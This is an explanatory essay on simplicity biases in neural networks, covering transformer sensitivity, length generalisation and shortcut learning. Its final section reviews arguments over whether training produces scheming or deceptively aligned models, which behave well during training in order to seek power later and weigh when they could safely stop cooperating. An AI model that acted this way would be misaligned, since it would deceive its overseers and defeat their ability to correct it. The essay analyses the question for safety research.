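In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads its input in order. With weights drawn from a wide distribution, random transformers computed much less sensitive functions than random LSTMs. With the starting weights engineers normally use, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower. The researchers then trained both designs on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random binary labels. Both learned more sensitive functions as training went on, but once they had fitted every label, the transformers' functions were less sensitive than the LSTMs'.

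Whether LSTMs or transformers learned parity better depended on how many bits mattered. LSTMs easily learned the parity of all 40 bits, while transformers struggled even to fit the training data. When only four of the 40 bits mattered, transformers learned the function from 30,000 examples, whereas LSTMs fitted every training example but did little better than chance on new ones. Transformers still learned it when 5–20% of the training labels were wrong.

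A sparse parity of four bits has a sensitivity of 4, compared with 20 for a random function of 40 bits, so a bias toward low sensitivity should help transformers learn it. But Bhattamishra and colleagues warn that this bias does not directly explain the transformers' success. They also point to how well each task suits each architecture. A machine that reads bits in order can compute full parity by storing one bit, but for a sparse parity it must also keep track of its position. For the kinds of circuit that resemble transformers, the sparse parity is easier.

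The transformers had an advantage on only some tasks. They did not learn the parity of five bits among 100, and the two designs performed similarly on related tasks with inputs of varying length.

### Why transformers rarely reach sensitive functions

Transformers can represent parity in principle, because layer normalisation can magnify small differences. It divides a position's activations by their standard deviation, so a tiny signal becomes large if the standard deviation is tiny too. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that this magnification has a price. For weights of a given size, the average squared magnification must be at least proportional to

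s / √(n log n),

where s is the function's sensitivity and n is the input length. For parity, s equals n, so the required magnification keeps growing with length. For majority, s grows only as √n, and the bound does not grow.

Strong magnification makes a network sensitive to small changes in its weights. Suppose layer normalisation scales a signal of size 0.001 up to 1 by dividing it by 0.001. If a small change in the weights adds unrelated variation of size 0.01, layer normalisation divides by about 0.01 instead, and the signal only reaches about 0.1.

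Hahn and Rofin's main theorem makes this precise for wide transformers whose outputs are −1 or 1. After an arbitrarily small random change to the weights, the output on sufficiently long inputs changes by an average squared amount of at least about s/n. This bound approaches zero for majority but is 1 for parity, the same error as a network that always outputs 0.

Any transformer that computes parity on long inputs is therefore at a very sharp minimum. Rescaling the weights cannot avoid this, so the usual objection to sharpness arguments has less force here. The result also implies that highly sensitive functions occupy little volume in weight space, which would explain why random transformers seldom compute them. If training gets close to a correct solution for parity but does not reach it exactly, the network will still fail on long enough inputs.

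In Hahn and Rofin's experiments on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with input length for parity, but for majority it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. They also trained transformers on parts of random ten-bit tables and used them to fill in the rest. The completed tables were less sensitive than the originals, and new transformers trained on them reached flatter minima than those trained on the originals.

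The theorem covers encoders and very long inputs, and it describes the loss around a solution, not how training proceeds. It also assumes that the network answers without writing out intermediate steps. If a transformer writes down the running parity after each bit, every step depends on only two bits. Hahn and Rofin found that sharpness then stayed low even at lengths of around 300.

### When the inputs contain errors

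A bias toward low sensitivity helped transformers ignore wrong labels, but it can hinder them when the inputs contain errors. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) computed each label from a clean string, then flipped some of the string's bits before training. They tested whether the network had learned the original function.

On majorities of three or five hidden bits, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs even at modest noise levels. Transformers also learned the parity of four out of 20 bits more often than LSTMs did. However, these functions are unusual because the original rule is also the best way to predict labels from the corrupted inputs.

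For most functions, the best rule for predicting the output from corrupted inputs differs from the original function. For example, if the function is the AND of two bits and each bit has a 30% chance of being flipped, then when the learner sees two 1s, both were really 1 only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so the best prediction is 0 for every input. Across 3,200 random functions of five to eight bits, the best rule for corrupted inputs was never more sensitive than the original function and was usually less sensitive. Transformers typically came close to the best possible accuracy on corrupted data but failed to recover the original function.

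In the AND example, the loss alone favours the simpler rule. To isolate the network's own bias, Peters and colleagues chose a function for which the original rule and a much less sensitive one predict the corrupted data almost equally well. Transformers learned the less sensitive rule. They could learn the original when the experimenters changed the loss to reward sensitivity, but only for a narrow range of reward strengths. LSTMs also failed to learn the original rule, but because they memorised the training data.

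### When more data make learning slower

Paren compared transformers with plain multilayer networks on parities in which half of the input bits mattered. More data helped the multilayer networks. With 10,000 training steps, they reliably learned parities on 16-bit inputs from 8,000 examples and on 22-bit inputs from 80,000. With the same number of steps, transformers did best with 8,000 examples and got worse with more. The table gives the transformer's accuracy on 18-bit inputs, first with 10,000 steps and then with steps proportional to the number of examples.

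| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training data | 10,000 steps: new data | Scaled steps: training data | Scaled steps: new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer memorised the data. With 80,000 examples, it did not fit the data in the same number of steps, but it learned the function perfectly in 100,000. More varied data therefore slowed training but did not prevent the transformer from learning the correct function. Starting on a tenth of the data and switching to all of it near the end also helped. Someone who compared results at only one number of steps could easily mistake slow learning for a preference against the function.

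The transformers handled wrong labels better than the multilayer networks, which often memorised the errors. The transformers had more trouble with larger parities. These differences may not come from attention alone, because the transformers had about 35 times as many weights and used weight decay, a lower learning rate and other training settings that the multilayer networks did not.

### Programs written for a transformer

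Sensitivity is defined for functions of a fixed number of bits, but a transformer, like a program, can process inputs of many lengths. If it has learned a general procedure from short examples, it should also handle longer ones. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposes that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs when a short program in the language RASP-L solves the task at every length.

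RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP, a programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. A program can change every symbol in the same way, or it can select earlier positions that meet a condition and combine their contents, as attention does. Each line fits into at most one layer, and programs have no loops. RASP-L also forbids arithmetic on positions. A program can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but it cannot find the middle of the input by halving its length.

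Zhou and colleagues suggest a simple model of training in which a transformer learns the shortest RASP-L program that fits its examples. This model resembles Solomonoff induction with a programming language chosen to suit the architecture.

Results on four tasks with short programs supported the proposal. Transformers trained to count from one number to another, on sequences of up to 60 numbers, were almost perfect on sequences of 150. They also generalised to longer inputs when finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying strings without repeated symbols. The researchers found no short program for addition, parity, or copying strings with repeated symbols. On addition and parity, accuracy was no better than chance once inputs were five or more symbols longer than in training.

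### The same task in a different format

The program a transformer needs to copy a string depends on whether symbols repeat. To copy "a c d b", it can find its last output symbol in the original string and write the symbol that follows. In "a b a a b", "a" occurs three times, so this rule does not identify the next symbol. The transformer has to work out its exact position instead, which RASP-L does not allow. On an ordinary computer, the same short loop copies both strings.

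Addition has a similar problem, since the network must find matching digits in two numbers. Zhou and colleagues put the same marker before matching digits, so that 54 + 37 became a5b4 + a3b7. They also had the network write the answer backwards, as b1a9, because carrying starts from the last digit. With markers, transformers writing answers in either order correctly added numbers longer than those in training if the sums needed little carrying. For sums such as 381 + 619, where every digit produces a carry, only networks that wrote answers backwards generalised to longer runs of carries than those in training. Networks that wrote answers forwards succeeded when the training data contained enough long runs.

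| Task | Generalised to longer inputs | Did not generalise |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | no repeated symbols | two symbols, repeated |
| Counting | training sequences of many lengths | training sequences all of one length |
| Addition with long carries | markers, answer written backwards | markers, answer written forwards |
| Parity | markers and running parity written out | answer only |

Counting also benefited from giving each number its own symbol. Zhou and colleagues left a function for reading decimal digits out of their library because it is unclear whether one transformer can read numbers of every length. When the task was to find the most frequent symbol, results got worse if the model was asked for intermediate steps that look natural to people but need a longer RASP-L program.

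These changes in format are better evidence for the proposal than the original list of successes and failures. The researchers designed RASP-L to leave out operations that seemed hard to learn, so it was bound to match some of the known failures. But they used RASP-L to predict which formats would help, and then confirmed the predictions.

They also tested it against the idea that transformers prefer functions expressible as low-degree polynomials. A transformer learned the AND of 20 bits from examples in which the last five were always 1. The lowest-degree function that fits these examples ignores those five bits, but the trained transformer used all 20. A one-line RASP-L program does the same by searching for any 0. The AND of 20 bits also has lower average sensitivity than the AND of 15, so the experiment does not show that RASP-L predicts better than sensitivity.

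### From a conjecture to theorems

RASP-L lacks a complete formal definition, so nobody can prove that a task has no program in it. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a related language, C-RASP, that allows such proofs. C-RASP programs count the earlier positions that meet a condition, then add, subtract and compare the counts. Majority is easy to write this way, but no C-RASP program computes parity at every length.

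Their theorem concerns an ideal learner that considers only transformers that compute the target function exactly on all inputs up to half the maximum length. Among these, it picks one with nearly the lowest penalty on layers, weight sizes, numerical precision and attention to distant positions. If a C-RASP program computes the function, the chosen transformer is correct on inputs up to the maximum length, provided that maximum is large enough. The theorem does not establish how large it must be, and ordinary training does not minimise this penalty.

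Huang and colleagues also trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols. Among 17 tasks that a machine with finite memory can solve, transformers generalised on the 13 that have a C-RASP program and failed on the other four. One of those four was to check whether the last symbol other than e is b, which a finite-memory machine can do by remembering a single fact. LSTMs did well across these tasks in earlier work.

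Whether transformers generalise to longer inputs depends on the length of the program as well as on whether one exists. C-RASP can compute parity if the input contains at most 50 ones, yet transformers trained on this task still fail on longer inputs. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, attribute this failure to the size of the program, which has to check 26 cases: whether the count is 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50. A program that checks whether there are more than 50 ones only has to include one number, which has six binary digits.

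For two restricted versions of C-RASP, the number of training examples needed provably grows at most exponentially with program size. Raising the limit from 50 to 100 nearly doubles the size of the parity program but adds only one digit to the counting program. The bound therefore grows exponentially with the limit for parity but only polynomially for counting. Because it is an upper bound, it is consistent with the failure on parity but does not prove that failure must occur.

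Changing the architecture changes which programs are short. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes copying, addition and parity each as a short RASP-L program run repeatedly. Looped transformers whose number of repetitions depended on the input generalised to longer inputs better than the baselines.

Researchers also disagree about whether training easily finds short programs. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large transformer with random weights mixes many computations together, so training may not find a short RASP program even when one exists. The theorems about C-RASP do not settle this because they too rely on idealised learners, as *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) notes.

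### Small transformers and large language models

The results above on noisy data, sharpness and length generalisation come from small transformers trained from scratch on artificial tasks. Even for models this small, the findings on sensitivity only partly hold for real text. On two datasets of film reviews, Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers and LSTMs both learned increasingly sensitive functions during training, but the transformers' final functions were not consistently less sensitive than the LSTMs'.

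Goldblum and colleagues found that GPT-3 gave higher probability to number sequences with shorter formulas, which is the most direct evidence from a large pretrained model. Formula length is a different measure from both sensitivity and RASP-L length. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training data, in which simple sequences are probably common. Training data cannot explain why untrained GPT-2 models favoured short repeating patterns. But attention can continue such a pattern by using earlier symbols, so this result is weak evidence about more complicated formulas.

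Zhou and colleagues report that early large language models also struggled with long addition and parity unless prompted carefully. This agrees with the results from small transformers, but it does not apply to current models that write out long chains of reasoning, since intermediate steps make both tasks much easier.

Pretraining may also change which tasks are simple. A task that needs a long program in an untrained transformer might need only a small addition to what a language model has already learned, such as how to find and continue an earlier pattern. An experiment could test this by further training the same large language model on tasks with short and long C-RASP programs, and comparing it with a copy that starts from random weights.

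## When does the preference for simplicity pick the wrong function?

A simplicity bias can pick the wrong function when the training data contain a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the labels during training but not in later use. Researchers call a network's reliance on such patterns shortcut learning. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes networks that were trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens that differed between hospitals.

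### A digit joined to a photograph

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues built images with an MNIST digit on top and a CIFAR-10 photograph below. One class paired 0s with cars and the other paired 1s with trucks, so either half was enough to predict the label. They measure simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between the classes needs. A single straight boundary separates the digits well, while the photographs need a more complicated one. The photographs were still learnable, since one network reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

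After training four kinds of image network on the joined images, the experimenters replaced the photograph in each test image with a randomly chosen one, so that it carried no information about the label. They then did the same with the digits. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation of the classes and 0.5 means chance, every network scored 1.00 with random photographs and between 0.50 and 0.54 with random digits, which shows that the networks had relied on the digit alone.

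Shah and colleagues also proved a result of this kind for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. One input is −1 for one class and 1 for the other. Another is 0 for one class and, for the other, −1 or 1 with equal probability. Each input predicts the label perfectly, but the second is uncorrelated with the label because its positive and negative values cancel. It therefore produces only a weak gradient at first, a mild form of the problem with parity. The network soon classifies almost everything correctly using the first, simpler input, and its weights on the second hardly change.

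The theory of maximum margins describes where the weights go after very long training, but in the image experiments training stopped once the loss fell below 0.01. The outcome therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the theory, even though a boundary that used both features would lie further from the training examples.

A shortcut does this much damage only when it is easier to learn than the intended feature. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) reports experiments on similar paired images in which the top half was the shortcut. Blanking out the top half left accuracy above 98% when that half was harder to learn than the bottom half, but reduced accuracy to about 50% when the top half was easier.

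### Do networks learn anything about the photographs?

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, reports that networks can learn to use the photographs in these joined images. The thesis studies how the modes of a network's weight tables change during training (spectral dynamics). It used a different training procedure from the earlier work, so its result does not necessarily contradict the earlier one.

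Yunis first trained a small network normally. Swapping each digit for one from the other class then raised the error rate to almost 100%, while swapping the photographs had no effect on it, as the earlier experiments would suggest. Yunis next recorded the strongest modes in each table of weights, retrained the network from new random weights, and blocked it from using the input directions of those modes. After many rounds, each blocking more directions, swapping the photographs caused an error rate of more than 70%. By then the blocking had removed much of the usable information in the digits, and the networks also made more errors on ordinary test images.

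The two findings are consistent because the photographs contain information that a network can learn, but a normally trained network doesn't use it while the digit is available. Switching to the Muon optimiser didn't change this, even though Muon learns strong and weak patterns at more similar speeds than SGD does. The blocking method also didn't improve on normal training in larger image networks.

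A network might still store information about the photographs without using it in its answers. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing only the last layer of a trained network and fitting the new layer on images where the digit and photograph often disagreed. When the digit had matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the new layer identified the vehicle almost as well as a network trained without the shortcut. When the digit had always matched, the new layer did no better than one fitted to a network trained only on digits, which reached 61.4%. So there is little sign that a network trained from scratch with a perfect shortcut learns about cars and trucks.

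Kirichenko and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it to distinguish land birds from water birds, using images where the background always matched the type of bird. On the hardest combination of bird and background, it was right 38.4% of the time. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its accuracy on the harder type of bird was 94%. The network could recognise the birds, but the background often had more influence on its answers.

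### Paying for a rule and for its mistakes

If 1% of the training images contradict the shortcut, a network can fit the labels better by learning about the photographs. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) try to predict when this benefit is large enough for the network to do so. They model ordinary training with the minimum description length principle, which Shaw and colleagues built into a training objective. The total description length is the number of bits needed to describe the function plus the number needed to describe the labels given the function. The first part is fixed for a given function, while the second grows with the number of examples. A label takes −log₂ q bits if the function gives it a probability of q.

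A shortcut that is right 90% of the time and gives its answers 90% probability needs 0.15 bits for each label it gets right and 3.32 bits for each one it gets wrong, an average of 0.469 bits per label. A rule that is right 99% of the time and gives its answers 99% probability needs an average of 0.081 bits per label.

Suppose the shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and the more accurate rule takes 2,000. The table also includes the option of using no rule and listing the labels, at one bit each.

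| Training examples | List of labels | Shortcut | More accurate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 bits | 147 bits | 2,008 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 569 bits | 2,081 bits |
| 10,000 | 10,000 bits | 4,790 bits | 2,808 bits |

With very little data, memorising takes the fewest total bits to describe the rule and the labels. With more data, the shortcut takes the fewest, until the more accurate rule has saved enough label bits to offset the extra 1,900 bits needed to describe it. It saves 0.388 bits per example, so this happens at about 4,900 examples. If the shortcut were right 95% of the time, the more accurate rule would need about 9,200 examples to overtake it. If the shortcut were always right, like the digits in the joined images, the longer rule would never overtake it, however much data there was.

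### How closely do trained networks follow the prediction?

Marty and colleagues tested the account on coloured handwritten digits. The task was to classify whether a digit was at least 5. In one test, the digit's shape always gave the right answer and its colour gave the right answer 75% of the time. Small networks relied on colour when they had few training examples and on shape when they had many. The researchers also varied the reliability and complexity of the features, and compared the dataset size at which the network switched features with the size at which the shortest description switched. The correlation was 0.976. The theory predicts an abrupt switch, but the networks switched gradually, probably because they could combine the two features.

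More data can also make a network less reliable. In another test, the digit's shape did not match the label in 15% of the images. Colour and a strip of pixels together predicted every label. The meaning of the colours was reversed in half of the images, and only the strip showed which meaning applied. To use the strip, a network had to memorise 100 random patterns. Networks relied mainly on shape when they had a moderate amount of data, but switched to the strip and the colour when they had more. That rule would fail on images with unfamiliar strips. With less data, the simplicity bias kept networks from relying on it.

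To measure a feature's complexity, Marty and colleagues trained the same kind of network on data where only that feature predicted the label, and added up the network's extra loss, in bits, on new examples before it had learned the feature. A feature that takes more examples to learn therefore counts as more complex. The high correlation shows that how quickly networks learn each feature on its own predicts which feature they will use when several are available. It is much weaker evidence that networks minimise K, because the experiment did not measure the length of a program for each feature.

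An experiment by Shah and colleagues suggests that neural networks can learn a simple function even when a more complex one would be more accurate. They trained networks to sort examples into two classes, using 40,000 examples that each consisted of 50 numbers. A single threshold on one of the numbers identified the class in 90% of the examples. That number gave no information in the rest, so a network that used it alone could reach 95% accuracy by guessing the rest. Each of the other 49 numbers predicted the class perfectly, but its values for the two classes alternated in seven bands, so separating them took six thresholds. Across 180 combinations of training settings, even the best networks relied only on the number that needed one threshold, and they got about 95% of new examples right. Networks trained without that number reached almost 100%, so they were able to learn the more complex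 function.

The shortcut left about 4,000 training labels undetermined, and the networks fitted most of them by memorising. Listing those labels takes about 4,000 bits, compared with perhaps 100 for five extra thresholds. A learner that minimised total program length would therefore have used one of the banded numbers. Marty and colleagues' measure could still fit the result if a network needs several thousand examples to learn the bands, since the bands would then count as more than 4,000 bits. But this would make the account a theory about what is easy for networks to learn, which can differ greatly from what has a short description.

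### Changing the bias to suit the data

*Neural Redshift* showed that the bias of a random network depends on its activation function, the nonlinear function in its neurons. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues used this to search for a better bias for each task. They built the activation function from straight segments joining about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network's weights with the function held fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the function to reduce the error on examples held back from the inner loop. Each round started with new random weights, so the function had to work for more than one network. They then fixed the final function and trained new networks with it.

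For image classification, this search made little difference. When it started from a ReLU, it ended close to the GeLU, a widely used smooth version of the ReLU. It made more difference when the network had to give its answer as a single number, such as the value assigned to 7 for an image of a 7. The table shows the percentage of images for which the class value nearest the output was correct. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

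| Activation function | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 76.7 | 73.9 | 42.9 | 16.1 |
| Learned on the same dataset | 79.7 | 75.1 | 54.1 | 22.6 |
| Learned on CIFAR-10 | 57.6 | 74.5 | 41.0 | 22.6 |

The images are the same as in the classification task, but a single output has to jump between values as the class changes. The learned activation functions produced networks with greater total variation, a complexity measure that adds up the rises and falls of the output along a straight line between two training examples. But the activation function learned on CIFAR-10 did much worse than the ReLU on MNIST, so more complexity is not always better. On SVHN, networks with the same total variation had different accuracies depending on their activation function, which suggests that some of the benefit came from properties that total variation doesn't measure.

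The ReLU is also poorly suited to tabular data, such as credit records. A small change in one column can change the right answer abruptly, whereas similar images usually have the same label. Across 16 tabular datasets, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data one column at a time. Learned activation functions closed the gap, and networks with a separate learned function for each column sometimes beat the trees. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and the ReLU did quite well on those where it was low.

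On modular addition, the search found wavy activation functions whose frequency depended on the modulus. Networks using them learned about ten times faster than ReLU networks and showed almost no grokking. With further training, some of them lost accuracy on new examples, while the ReLU networks that had grokked did not.

These were small networks, but the best bias also depends on the task for CLIP, a family of larger models that match images with text. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) adjusted the bias of CLIP models and measured it by how strongly the models responded to gradual changes across an image compared with fine detail. After further training, models with a stronger bias toward gradual changes did better on images that differed from the training data, while models with a weaker bias were better at resisting adversarial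 attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause mistakes.

Activation functions can also influence which shortcut a network takes. Teney and colleagues used ten classes of images that each joined a digit and a photograph, and ReLU networks scored no better than chance on the photographs. A learned activation function made networks rely more on the photographs, though with long enough training they went back to relying mainly on the digits. The outer loop that found this function needed images in which only the photograph predicted the label. In the original training images both halves always agreed, so the knowledge of which half matters had to come from elsewhere, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply.

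## Can these findings tell us which goals training selects?

A network that sorts joined images by the digit and one that sorts them by the vehicle give the same answers throughout training. AI safety researchers worry that something similar could happen with goals, so that good behaviour in training would not reveal why a model behaves well. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) examines when training produces a model that is itself an optimiser, and what its objective would be. Such a model searches for outputs that score well on its own objective. In deceptive alignment, it behaves well in training only because this helps it pursue a different objective later.

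Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training as a way of gaining power later. He estimates that standard methods would produce a schemer about 25% of the time, if the model is goal-directed, understands its own training and is somewhat more capable than people. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the chance that scheming emerges by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less. Much of this gap comes from disagreement about inductive bias.

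### Many goals, one behaviour

Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. The counting argument, as Carlsmith presents it, goes like this:

1. A model that performs well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as collecting coins or getting the reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, provided that performing well in training helps to achieve it.
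3. Among models that perform well, there are therefore more schemers than non-schemers.
4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

The last step assumes that training is about equally likely to produce each of the models counted. Carlsmith doubts this. Even if there were 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, 100 steps of gradient descent could offset this ratio if each step halved the number of candidates. A large training run has far more than 100 steps. Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version of the argument: because so many goals could lead to scheming, we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a good reason to think training avoids it.

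Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would rule out ordinary learning. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. About 10^430,000,000 functions fit those examples, and almost all of them get most other sums wrong, yet trained networks generalise. Belrose and Pope conclude that a kind of outcome is not more likely just because there are more possible outcomes of that kind, and they reject the looser version for the same reason.

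Hubinger, who has made several of the arguments for deceptive alignment, replied that we should count programs instead of functions. If programs are 100 bits long and a rule for addition takes 20 bits, the other 80 can have any values without affecting the result, so 2^80 programs contain the rule. If storing the training answers takes 60 bits, the other 40 can give any answers to the remaining sums, but there are only 2^40 such programs. Programs with the rule therefore outnumber those that store the answers by about a trillion to one. This count predicts generalisation, and it gives programs the same weights as Solomonoff induction.

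A later comment on the essay applies this to goals. The description of a schemer can leave the goal blank, to be filled by whatever bits come next, whereas the description of a helpful model has to specify helpfulness. Counting and simplicity then become the same argument, and the number of possible goals adds nothing further. The argument depends on how many more bits it takes to describe a well-behaved model than a schemer, in a language that reflects how networks learn.

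The comparison with overfitting is also imperfect, because a network that memorises has to store the training answers, whereas a schemer could work out the right behaviour from knowledge it needs anyway. The failure of the argument about overfitting therefore does not refute the argument about scheming.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses a geometrical puzzle, Bertrand's paradox, to show that the answer depends on what we count. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then a random line across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we pick its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point on a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle. Similarly, counting goals, programs or weight settings can give different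 answers. For real networks, the distribution of starting weights is a natural choice. Hubinger accepts counting weight settings in principle, but thinks researchers don't yet understand them well enough to do it.

### Is a schemer's goal shorter?

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, compares three kinds of model that all understand what their training rewards. One has the intended goal built in. Another has a pointer to it, such as an instruction to find out what a certain person wants and do that. The third has an unrelated long-term goal and behaves well for strategic reasons. The simplicity argument is then:

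1. All three need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so their descriptions differ mainly in the part that specifies the goal.
2. For the first two kinds, that part gets longer as the intended goal gets more complicated.
3. A deceptive model can have the simplest long-term goal available, however complicated the intended goal is.
4. If training favours short descriptions and the intended goal is complicated enough, training favours the deceptive model.

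The measure here is the length of the code needed to write down the model's algorithm. Musat's theorem relates this measure to the weights of looped networks, but only in the limit of very complex functions, where a difference of a few dozen bits between two goals would be negligible. The experiments on small ReLU networks measured the LZ complexity of a table of outputs. Two models that behave identically have identical tables, so LZ complexity cannot distinguish them even if their goals differ.

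Carlsmith tries to estimate how many weights a schemer would save. If 1% of a trillion-weight model stores 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty, each concept takes about a million weights, or a millionth of the model. But a schemer also needs these concepts to understand what its training rewards, so it can save weights only on the pointer that turns a concept into a goal. Picking one of 2^50 concepts takes about 50 bits. At one weight per bit, that is 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

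Whether 50 bits is small depends on how simplicity affects training. It is negligible if simplicity matters only because it leaves more weights for other computations, which Carlsmith finds the most convincing reason for simplicity to matter. If each extra bit instead halves a model's probability, 50 bits make it about 10^15 times less likely. Hubinger also measures the problem in bits, and thinks a disadvantage of 10 bits might be easy to overcome but 10,000 might require a fundamentally different way of training, although nobody has obtained either number by measuring a network.

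Carlsmith points out that a strong preference for simple goals could also produce strange ones. A model trained to collect coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen in the universe, if that were the simplest long-term goal, even though hydrogen played no part in its training. This would be less likely if concepts used often in training were easier to turn into goals, but that would also favour the intended goal.

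The argument's first premise treats the goal as a separate part of the model. Belrose and Pope think goals are mostly a way of describing patterns of behaviour. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes treatment plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The system contains an explicit objective, but its behaviour depends on both the language model and the classifier. Given enough proposals, they expect the system to pick plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than plans to blackmail the hospital. If a trained network has no separable goal, comparing the lengths of goals does little to predict which network training will produce.

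### The computation that deception needs

The hope that speed works against schemers rests on a different set of premises:

1. A model that wants what its training rewards can start on the task directly.
2. A schemer must first work out that doing the task serves its own goal, and must also check whether it can safely stop cooperating.
3. This extra reasoning takes computation.
4. If training favours models that compute less, it favours non-schemers.

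Carlsmith imagines a model with 1,000 layers that can take up to 10,000 steps in sequence. If a schemer spends ten of them deciding to cooperate, it uses 0.1% of the available steps. By a generous estimate, its simpler goal saves a million weights, which is only 0.0001% of the model. Carlsmith therefore guesses that the speed disadvantage matters more. However, the two percentages refer to different resources, and nobody knows how much each matters in training. Carlsmith also acknowledges that a schemer could do the extra reasoning in parallel with useful work, or store the conclusion and look it up the next time.

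The fourth premise has the least support. Hubinger describes speed as usually "more of a hard cap" than a gradual preference, because an ordinary network's running time is fixed. A cap rules out a schemer only if the schemer's extra reasoning exceeds it. The studies of depth in trained networks found no clear preference for the shorter of two computations that fit the data equally well.

Belrose and Pope cite two other findings as evidence against scheming. The first is that deep residual networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which should make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to learn. But this finding came from image classifiers, and a language model that writes out its reasoning isn't limited to one pass through its layers. The second is the bias toward low frequencies, which matters because a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs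 that it could escape. This is a reasonable consideration, but the bias depends on how the data are arranged. A sign that barely changes the text might greatly change the model's internal activations, and the change in behaviour would then not be a high-frequency function of those activations.

### Penalising slow models

If training has no natural speed bias, engineers could try to add one. *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), also by Hubinger, discusses the difficulties. A strong enough penalty on running time favours a lookup table, which is fast but useless on new inputs. Milder penalties can also favour programs that generalise badly. Suppose a model must predict how 100 balls move in a box, and in the training data each ball collides only with its six nearest neighbours. A general program checks all 4,950 pairs of balls, while a faster one checks only the 300 neighbouring pairs. The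 faster program fits the training data but fails once the balls mix.

A useful penalty therefore has to balance speed against simplicity, which again raises the problem of how much weight to give each. Penalising circuit size, which reflects both, fixes their relative weight. Hubinger sees no particular reason why this weighting should favour honest models, but doesn't rule it out. Another option is to penalise the average amount of computation instead of the maximum, for example by rewarding short chains of thought. Hubinger expects this to discourage deceptive reasoning on easy inputs, where it would waste computation, but not necessarily on hard ones.

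*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* raises a more basic problem, which is that even the most economical model might produce a deceptive one:

1. Suppose that the fastest way to handle some set of tasks is to search for a suitable model for each task, and that on at least one of them this search finds a deceptive model.
2. Combine all the tasks into one large task.
3. The smallest circuit that solves the large task has to contain that search, so it too will sometimes produce a deceptive model.

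The argument relies on the fact that the fastest search does not find the fastest model. Suppose two programs solve a task equally well. One is 20 bits long and takes 1,000 steps to run, and the other is 40 bits long and takes ten. The kind of search that motivates Levin's Kt finds the first after about a billion steps and the second after about 11 trillion. A penalty on total computation therefore favours stopping at the short, slow program, unless it will be run more than about 11 billion times. This means that a speed bias on the outer model biases its search towards simple models.

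This result assumes that a search which leads to deception exists, and that searching requires fewer computational resources than the alternatives. If speed means circuit depth, a circuit could instead store a solution for every task and look up the right one, which takes few levels but many gates. The argument also concerns the smallest possible circuit, and nobody has shown that gradient descent finds such circuits.

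### Does scale weaken the speed bias?

Hubinger suggests that larger networks are less biased toward speed and more biased toward simplicity. A short but slow algorithm may fit only in a larger network, so training a larger network can select the simplest algorithm from a wider range. If this is right, any protection that a bias toward speed offers against scheming will weaken as models grow.

Hubinger's main evidence is double descent, in which a network's error on new data first falls as the network gets bigger, then rises to a peak near the size at which it can just fit its training data, then falls again. Hubinger treats the smallest network that fits the training data as the fastest one, and infers from its high error on new data that real data favour simplicity over speed.

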